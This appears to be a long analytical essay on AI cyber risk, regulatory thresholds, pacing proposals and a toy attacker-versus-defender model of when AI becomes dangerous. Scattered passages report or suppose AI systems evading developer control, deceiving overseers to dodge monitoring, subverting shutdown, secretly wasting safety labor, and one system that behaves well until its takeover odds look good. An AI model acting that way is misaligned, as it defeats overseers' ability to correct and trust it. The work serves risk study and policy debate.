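On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software, originally designed for authorized security tests, that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack, often with cheap open models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but they were noisy and easy to detect.

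None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It had earlier forecast, fairly accurately, that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. So little of the available defense had been deployed that many victims lacked even the protections that existed before AI. For example, an organization that left an old password in a public file only needed someone to delete it.

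AI makes such delays more costly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that half of the users who still lack a fix install it every *h* days, and that attackers need *e* days to turn the published fix into a working attack. The share of users still exposed when the attack is ready is

(1/2)^(*e*/*h*)

If *h* is 30 and *e* is 60, a quarter of users are exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and users install the fix at the same rate, 95% are exposed. To bring the share back to a quarter, users would have to become 30 times faster too, with half of those without the fix installing it each day. These numbers are invented, but New Zealand's NCSC warns in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. It advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in, and to plan how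 to detect them and recover.

Defenders could also use AI to speed up, but they have less freedom to do so than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, opens *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker mostly needs a method that works and a way to avoid detection. A defender who wants an AI agent to repair a hospital's network has to persuade the people who will be responsible if it disconnects the intensive care unit. Chismon also thinks autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

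A society's defenses also depend on how much it spends on them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, and it warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Patching software faster has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried work on flaws that AI had found. One confirmed case helps explain why a bank or hospital might test a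 fix for weeks before installing it, even when attackers need only days to exploit the flaw, but it doesn't show that fast patching usually does more harm than good.

Access to the best tools is also uneven. In November, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The restriction keeps the more dangerous form away from most criminals, and a security company that gets access can protect many customers. But a small hospital without such a supplier has to use a more limited tool, while attackers can use open-weight models that are only months behind at hacking.

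The reassurance that ordinary precautions are enough may not last, because it applies to attacks that people have made with cheap tools, and the strongest models can do more. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the designers had planted no flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the agency's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. A test network can't show how a power company's staff would respond to a real attack. Still, if models can find weaknesses that a test's designers didn't put there, organizations will need more than the precautions they have neglected so far.

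In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They therefore urge institutional reform. This fits the autumn's attacks well, because most victims lacked working procedures rather than better technology.

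However, organizations' slowness in adopting new tools may hold back people's defenses more than it protects them. A criminal group can start using a new attack tool in an afternoon, without a procurement process or a safety review, while the hospital it attacks may need months to approve the AI system that would have fixed the flaw the tool exploits.

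## Which comparison laws and company policies use

Most laws and company policies use a fixed figure to decide which models a rule covers, then describe the danger by comparing the model with something specific, such as rival models or the developer's own controls. Few measure an AI system against everything a society could do to stop it.

### Legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act compares a model with its rivals. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition ranks models without considering whether the rivals would oppose the model or could stop it. A model that equals the leader in 2026 but trails it by a year in 2027 no longer meets the definition, although it can still break into the same neglected pump controllers. The most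 advanced model would meet the definition even if every model were harmless.

Alongside this definition, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. Because this figure is fixed, many older models stay covered after rivals overtake them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the figure, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The number of users affects the opposition a model would face, because a model that thousands of businesses rely on is harder to switch off.

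California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, compares a model with the people who are supposed to control it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
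- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

An escape alone doesn't meet this definition. OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control for days in July without doing nearly that much damage. To decide whether a similar escape could foreseeably kill 50 people, a developer has to consider how well hospitals and power companies would withstand it, so the definition implicitly depends on society's defenses too.

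SB 53 comes closest to a comparison with overseers in its incident-reporting rules. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

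The widest comparison appears in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and the bill would ban any system that meets either definition. One covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

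The definition based on human performance doesn't account for opposition to the system. A system could do most office work as well as people do and still have no chance of defeating a society that has thousands of similar systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill covers systems that are far from able to take over.

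The definition based on disempowerment is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, though undermining one government is a much lower bar than disempowering humanity. This definition would also be hard to enforce. Sanders and Casar's bill would create an agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that could disempower humanity might be able to prevent its own destruction, so the agency would have to act earlier, based on a forecast. The bill partly provides for this by having the agency watch for warning signs, such as models that subvert shutdown commands, and by pausing advanced development until the agency has rules in place. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

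### What a compute figure leaves out

A compute threshold has no comparison class because it doesn't depend on who would resist the model. It treats two models that each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the same way, even if one runs in a sealed laboratory and the other manages a country's power grid. The threshold can still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, provided it picks out the right ones.

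SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Kaplan and McCandlish both put most of the company's 2026 Claude models below that figure, so those models were not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic must still follow the law's rules for frontier developers, because they apply to any developer that has trained even one frontier model. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to models below the figure.

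The strongest models may still be above the filter's threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that a statement about "most" Claude models could be true even if Mythos and Fable used more. The filter would then catch the top model but miss the ones just below it, which can also be dangerous if they have more access or weaker monitoring.

Anthropic called SB 53's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, as IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the tenfold reduction would offset about two years of those gains. At a factor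 of six, it would offset about 15 months. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

Low training compute is also a problem for proposed international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because authorities would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be enough to train a dangerous model, or may soon be.

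### Risk added beyond existing tools

Company policies use more comparisons than the laws do. Some clauses concern what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserves the "critical" level of hacking for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. One level in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 compares a model with its overseers. A model reaches that level when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control.

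Anthropic's February 2026 policy also takes into account how much access a model has. It covers, for example, a model that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive systems, and that has only moderate skill at acting alone and hiding what it does. A model could come to fit this description without any new training if the company gave it more to do.

Other clauses concern added risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect if a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold for "high" biological risk is meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. SB 53 similarly excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model.

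The size of the added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, a 3% chance with last year's AI model and a 4% chance with a new one. The new model raises the chance by three percentage points from the 2021 baseline and by one point from last year's. A company that objected to an increase of two points or more would hold the model back if it used the 2021 baseline and release it if it used last year's.

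OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, and California's leaves out AI models of any date, so a developer can't excuse a new model by showing that it adds little danger beyond last year's. But a baseline fixed in 2021 also misses any later improvement in defenses. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA might now be much better at screening their customers, so the same help from a model would lead to fewer weapons. An estimate of today's danger should include current tools and defenses, while the 2021 baseline remains useful for showing how much danger AI has added in total.

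### How competitor clauses can raise the total risk

A competitor clause allows a company to relax its safeguards, or keep developing, because of what other companies have done. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's adoption of its protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause even if other companies did not. It now promises to delay mainly when it has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

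The companies' reason is that restraint by one of them may achieve little, since a criminal who can't get past one model's safeguards can use another model. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argues that a leading company can more easily pull others toward good practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

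Even so, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and every company allows itself any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release brings the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, and the 24th to almost 10%. No company has broken its rule, because each measured its release against a world that already contained the earlier ones. If they had all measured the total risk against the original 1%, they would have had to stop after the first release.

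OpenAI's framework has conditions that should slow this down. Before relaxing its requirements, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But a company that judges each adjustment separately could still approve a long series of increases in risk that are each too small to count as meaningful.

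Competitor clauses are easier to justify for misuse than for takeover. A criminal needs only one poorly guarded model, so a second one adds little. But two misaligned models could each attempt a takeover. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75%. A company that held its model back would nearly halve the risk, unless holding back made the other model more dangerous, as Anthropic assumes in its argument about who sets the pace.

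### Buying time for defenders

A rule that bound every company would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses, because no company would fall behind by following it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During this period, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models.

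The wait would delay the next model without weakening the new one. The developer could still use the new model to look for security flaws, study its behavior, and share it with defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The next model would face stronger defenses if people used the time well, but would be just as dangerous if nobody used the time. For example, if half of the users who lack a security fix install it every 30 days, an extra 60 days reduces the share still exposed to a quarter of what it would have been, and 90 days to an eighth.

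*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) described the aim as slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". It suggested that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The proposed wait would probably gain much less time than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are highly uncertain and based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

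*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modeling.

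Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it in place as progress accelerated would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. At the patching rate above, 72% of the exposed users would still be exposed after 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe thing is to stop.

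Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

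Both views can be right, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland measures its effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. Better monitoring could greatly reduce the chance that someone copies the weights unnoticed, which could matter far more than three days. However, it is unclear how much Anthropic's security has improved.

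Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement. In the meantime, the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models until their safeguards are good enough. Like a training threshold, a cap takes no account of anyone's defenses. But a regulator enforcing a cap would mainly have to measure computing power. Blocking individual models would require judging whether each one is too risky, and Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid disputes over those judgments given the present state of risk assessment.

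## How the date of danger moves when the comparison changes

The same AI system could become dangerous in about a year, in several years or never, depending on the defenders it faces. A small model shows how far the date can move. It is only an illustration, and all its values are invented. Each side has a single number for its capability, and the attacking system crosses the danger threshold when

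*A* / *D* ≥ *m*

where *A* is the attacker's capability, *D* is the defenders' combined capability and *m* is the margin the attacker needs. For now *m* is 1, so danger begins when the attacker draws level. The attacker's doubling time, which is how long its capability takes to double, is four months.

### Defenders who stand still and defenders who improve

Suppose the defenders start 16 times as strong as the attacker and never improve. The attacker needs four doublings, or 16 months, to catch up. Anyone who measures a future system against today's defenses is in effect making this comparison.

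If the defenders double every eight months, they are still four times as strong after 16 months. The attacker catches up after 32 months, when it has doubled eight times and they have doubled four times. In general, if the defenders start *s* times as strong, the number of months until the crossing is

log₂ *s* / (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

where *a* is the attacker's doubling time and *b* is the defenders'. Defenders who double every five months hold out for 80 months, even though they are improving more slowly than the attacker. If they double every four months, the attacker never catches up, however capable it becomes.

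### Defenders who follow a few months behind

Rival AI systems tend to reach the leader's level some months later, as the measured lags suggest. The defenders might make up for this with more computers and more people. If they trail by *L* months, have *k* times the attacker's resources, and improve along the same path with doubling time *d*, the ratio of attacker to defenders is

2^(*L*/*d*) / *k*

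If defenders lag an attacker by six months and capability doubles every four months, the attacker is one and a half doublings ahead, which makes it 2.8 times as capable for the same resources. If the defenders also have ten times the resources, the ratio of the attacker's capability to theirs is about 0.28. That ratio stays the same as long as the lag, the doubling time and the resource advantage do.

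The effect of a lag therefore depends on how many doublings it covers rather than how many months. If the defenders have ten times the attacker's resources, that makes up for a lag of 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at this pace. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same advantage makes up for only 3.3 months, and a six-month lag gives a ratio of 6.4 in the attacker's favor. If the attacker's progress sped up to that rate suddenly, it would draw level with the defenders about two and a half months later.

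This calculation assumes that the defenders still trail by six months after progress speeds up. That could happen if they rely on copying finished systems, because collecting a system's outputs and training on them takes time. But if they use AI to speed up their own research, they might stay one and a half doublings behind, which would shrink their lag to six weeks and keep the ratio at 0.28.

### When defenses arrive late

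Society may also take a long time to install a defense that already exists. If rollout adds 24 months to the six-month lag, and capability again doubles every four months, the defenders are seven and a half doublings behind. The ratio is then about 18, even though they still have ten times the resources. It would fall to 1 if rollout took about seven months instead, or if AI progress slowed so that capability doubled only every nine months.

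Rollout delays can slow attackers too. If the attacker needs 18 months to build robots and the factories to make them, the defenders' net lag is 12 months and the ratio is 0.8. An attack that uses only software may face almost no delay, so the same society could be safe from a robot army but not from a hacker. Kokotajlo and Davidson's dispute about six-month lags depends partly on which kind of attack they have in mind.

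Defenders start ahead of some attackers. AISI describes the months before open-weight models match closed ones as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. Suppose a criminal's model is six months behind the defenders' model. If the defenders still take 24 months to roll out what they build, they end up 18 months behind the criminal and the ratio is 2.3. If they take six months, the two sides have equally good tools and the ratio is 0.1.

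### When defenders change sides

In the first lagging case, where the ratio was 0.28, the defenders together had 3.54 times the attacker's capability. That total includes AI systems that might not fight on people's side. The attacker matches the defenders if about 72% of the defending capacity stands aside, or if about 36% joins the attacker. The second figure is half the first because each system that changes sides both weakens the defenders and strengthens the attacker. If copies of one model made up 40% of the defending capacity, a flaw that made them all change sides would put the attacker ahead.

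When progress is faster, the attacker needs less of the defending capacity to defect. With a doubling time of two months, the six-month lag gives a ratio of 0.8. This is still below the danger threshold, though the attacker reaches it if 10% of the defending capacity joins the attack or 20% stands aside. In this model, a steady lag doesn't bring danger by itself, but acceleration, slow rollout or defection can, and less of each is enough when they occur together.

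### How fast capability doubles

Researchers often estimate doubling times from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) described a similar speedup, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

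AI hacking capability has also been growing faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time since late 2024, down from the institute's estimate of eight months three months earlier. The company Lyptus Research found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 2.7 months for a broad range of labor-market tasks.

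The table applies the lag formula to these estimates, again giving the defenders ten times the resources. The calculation assumes that a system able to handle tasks twice as long is twice as strong, which may well be false.

| Tasks | Doubling time | Ratio with a 6-month lag | Ratio with a 30-month lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 0.15 | 0.83 | The Decoder |
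| Software, 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 0.19 | 2.5 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 0.21 | 3.8 | The Decoder |
| Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 0.24 | 8.3 | AISI |
| Software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 0.26 | 13 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Labor market | 2.7 months | 0.47 | 220 | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* |

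With a six-month lag, none of the estimates brings the ratio to 1. With a 30-month lag, the results range from just below the danger threshold to more than 200 times that threshold. The doubling time therefore matters far more when a society is slow to install its defenses.

The labor-market figure deserves the least weight. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* warns that a doubling time can look very short when success hardly depends on task length. If a system's success rate falls by only two percentage points each time task length doubles, then a two-point improvement at every length doubles the length it can handle at a given success rate, even though it completes barely more work than before.

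Some of the speedup in software may also come from the way METR measures it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem to speed up while AI systems were passing through the two-to-30-minute range.

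The software estimates hold up better against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies both sides' capability equally cancels out of the ratio, but an error in the doubling time does not. With a 30-month lag, changing a four-month doubling time by 10% moves the ratio from 18 to either 11 or 32.

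The most capable systems are the hardest to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after AISI's February estimate, were well above the trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

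Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded in November that capabilities at the company were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. If the earlier doubling time was four months and the defenders still trailed by six months, the ratio would be 0.8 at twice the rate. Across METR's range it would run from 0.39 to 2.3, so the example could fall on either side of the danger threshold.

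Outsiders can't fully check that result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the acceleration surprised people who follow the field closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters saw an 8 to 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

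### What a single ratio leaves out

An attacker can be far ahead in one skill and far behind in another. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Some of the new tasks were much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A takeover might require both hacking and good strategic judgment. An attacker with a ratio of 5 in hacking and 0.1 in strategy could fail, even though its average ratio is above 1.

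Benchmarks may also overstate what systems can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant exaggeration on both sides of the ratio would cancel out. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, which would mean a longer doubling time.

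Even the idea of doubling a capability is doubtful. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so an exponential trend in task length could reflect linear progress in ability. If attackers' and defenders' abilities both grew linearly, a fixed lag would matter less over time. After ten years of such growth, defenders who trailed by six months would have 95% of the attacker's ability for the same resources.

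The ratio model also treats attack and defense as equally easy to improve. Suppose each advance in AI doubles the attacker's strength but makes the defenders only one and a half times as strong, because they have to protect every target and the attacker can choose one. If both sides advance every four months, the defenders' 16-fold lead runs out after about 39 months instead of lasting forever. In software, defense could improve faster than attack if developers fixed each flaw once for everyone.

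Tests of hacking skill don't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat AISI's hardest test. AISI planned to add active defenders to its simulated networks. Tests without them measure attackers' strength better than they measure the ratio of attackers' strength to defenders'.

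Nobody knows the right value of *m* either. One way to choose it is to read the ratio as the odds of success, much as Elo gaps translate into odds in chess. A ratio of 1 then means a 50% chance, and 0.28 means 22%. On this reading, the defenders in the first lagging case aren't safe at all if the attacker can try several times. For a chance of success *p*, the required margin is

*m* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

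Someone who calls a system dangerous at a 10% chance sets the threshold at a margin of 0.11. Against defenders who start 16 times as strong and never improve, the system reaches that margin after about three months. Someone who waits for a 90% chance sets the threshold at a margin of 9, which the system reaches after 29 months. The attacker and defenders are the same in both cases, so the 26-month difference comes entirely from how much risk each person accepts.

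### Where the doubling times come from

The ratio model takes both doubling times as given, but in practice they depend on how much work people and AI systems put into each side and how much progress that work produces. Greenblatt raised a version of this question about alignment, asking how much labor it takes to move from one level of AI capability to the next, and how much it takes to make systems at the second level safe once those at the first level are safe.

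Suppose a company spends 95% of its labor on capabilities and 5% on alignment, a split Greenblatt used as an example. If a doubling on either side took the same amount of labor, capabilities would double 19 times for each doubling in alignment. Alignment would keep pace only if its doublings took a nineteenth as much labor. If they took two nineteenths, alignment would advance half as fast as capabilities, like the defenders above who held out for 32 months. Adding more AI labor in the same proportions would speed up both sides equally, so it could make a crossing happen sooner but couldn't cause one that wasn't already coming.

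Greenblatt considered a company that already had AI systems it could trust with all its safety work, and guessed roughly that it would need 20 years of work, at human speed, from more than 100,000 of these systems before it built much more capable ones. At 40 times human speed, this would take six months, and Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that the more capable systems would arrive sooner. But the systems developed along the way would also work faster, which might cut the time needed to weeks. Taking this into account, Greenblatt put the chance that alignment would keep up at about 80%, but called the modeling oversimplified.

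The 80% applies only if the company gets trustworthy systems. Greenblatt put the risk of failing to get them at about 70% if companies divided their safety work as they seemed likely to, and 25% if they divided it ideally. Greenblatt later thought part of the higher figure was too pessimistic. How well a company uses its 5% could therefore matter as much as how large that share is.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Greenblatt had earlier spoken of a million systems working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much labor. Greenblatt replied that the difference was within the margin of error. If the supply of AI labor doubled every four months, it would take almost two years to grow 50-fold, so this uncertainty alone could move the date by more than most of the changes above.

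The returns on capabilities and alignment research may also be linked. If small experiments reveal little about large systems, both kinds of research will be slow. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but noted that a simple insight into intelligence could speed up capabilities and leave alignment behind. Capabilities researchers also tend to get clearer feedback. They can see whether a system solves more problems, whereas someone looking for hidden goals is studying a system that may be trying to conceal them. Researchers can partly get around this by practicing on systems they have trained to misbehave.

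A better model would need separate returns for different defenses, since finding software flaws and checking an AI system's motives are very different kinds of work. It would also have to account for the possibility that the AI systems doing this work defect. Suppose the defenders have a 16-fold lead and both sides double every four months, so the lead would last indefinitely. If the defenders' AI systems secretly waste half of their labor and progress slows in proportion, the defenders double only every eight months, and the lead runs out after 32 months.

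## Which comparison optimists and pessimists assume

Two people can agree about how capable AI systems will become and still disagree about whether those systems will take over, because they imagine the systems facing different opposition. Many of the best-known arguments about AI risk differ in this way. Writers rarely name the comparison class, but each argument depends on a particular one.

### A leap that gradual progress doesn't remove

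Yudkowsky and Soares measure AI against all of humanity, since what they call "After" begins when AI systems could kill everyone. Their argument doesn't require one system to be far ahead of its rivals, and in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they apply the same reasoning to a set of superintelligences. A footnote discusses the idea that several superintelligences could police each other. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people would get only one real test of this, because any trial with systems too weak to kill everyone would take place under different conditions.

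On this view, stronger opposition postpones the leap but doesn't remove it. Even if better defenses give people ten more years before any AI system could defeat them, developers will still have to align systems that could win by relying on methods they learned from systems that couldn't.

A developer might try to get around this by convincing a weaker system that it could take over and training it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system that falls for fake weapons differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. They also discuss Newtonian mechanics, which passed many tests but fails near the speed of light. One of the few early warnings was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often that happens. Engineers also used Newtonian mechanics to send astronauts to the Moon,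 far from where people had first tested it.

A smooth rise in capability could also cause a sudden change in behavior. In the 2025 exchange between Barak, Kokotajlo and others, one participant imagined a system whose estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. It attempts takeover when the estimate reaches 23%. Until then it behaves well, so its developers learn little from watching it. They might trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. People would probably survive to study the attempt, but the developers would still have to guess whether their fixes would work when the real chance was 50% or 90%.

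Another participant compared the leap to exponential growth. Multiplying a number by 0.9 fifty times shrinks it to about 0.5% of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.1 fifty times makes it 117 times as large. Similarly, a hostile system whose copies spread slightly more slowly than people removed them would die out, while one whose copies spread slightly faster might soon be everywhere.

### A world that AI has already changed

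Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try but disagrees that they can learn nothing about alignment before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. For instance, researchers can experiment with toy versions of alignment failures and study how a system might change its behavior to look better aligned than it is. But companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may push ahead anyway. Christiano thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

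Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about what a dangerous system would face. Yudkowsky often describes a system that easily builds nanotechnology and overpowers humanity after a single failure. Christiano accepts that this would happen if an extraordinarily powerful AI appeared by magic and people failed to align it, but he says other AI systems would come first. By the time such a powerful AI arrived, those earlier systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research. He also doesn't expect systems to hide their abilities until they are ready, because training favors systems that do impressive things.

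This is less comforting than it may sound, because people have already died in one of Christiano's two possibilities. He also thinks that a takeover could well look like an abrupt coup, and that the gap between AI that only does research and AI that controls killer robots everywhere seems to be less than a year. A society that takes two years to install a new defense would benefit little from that time.

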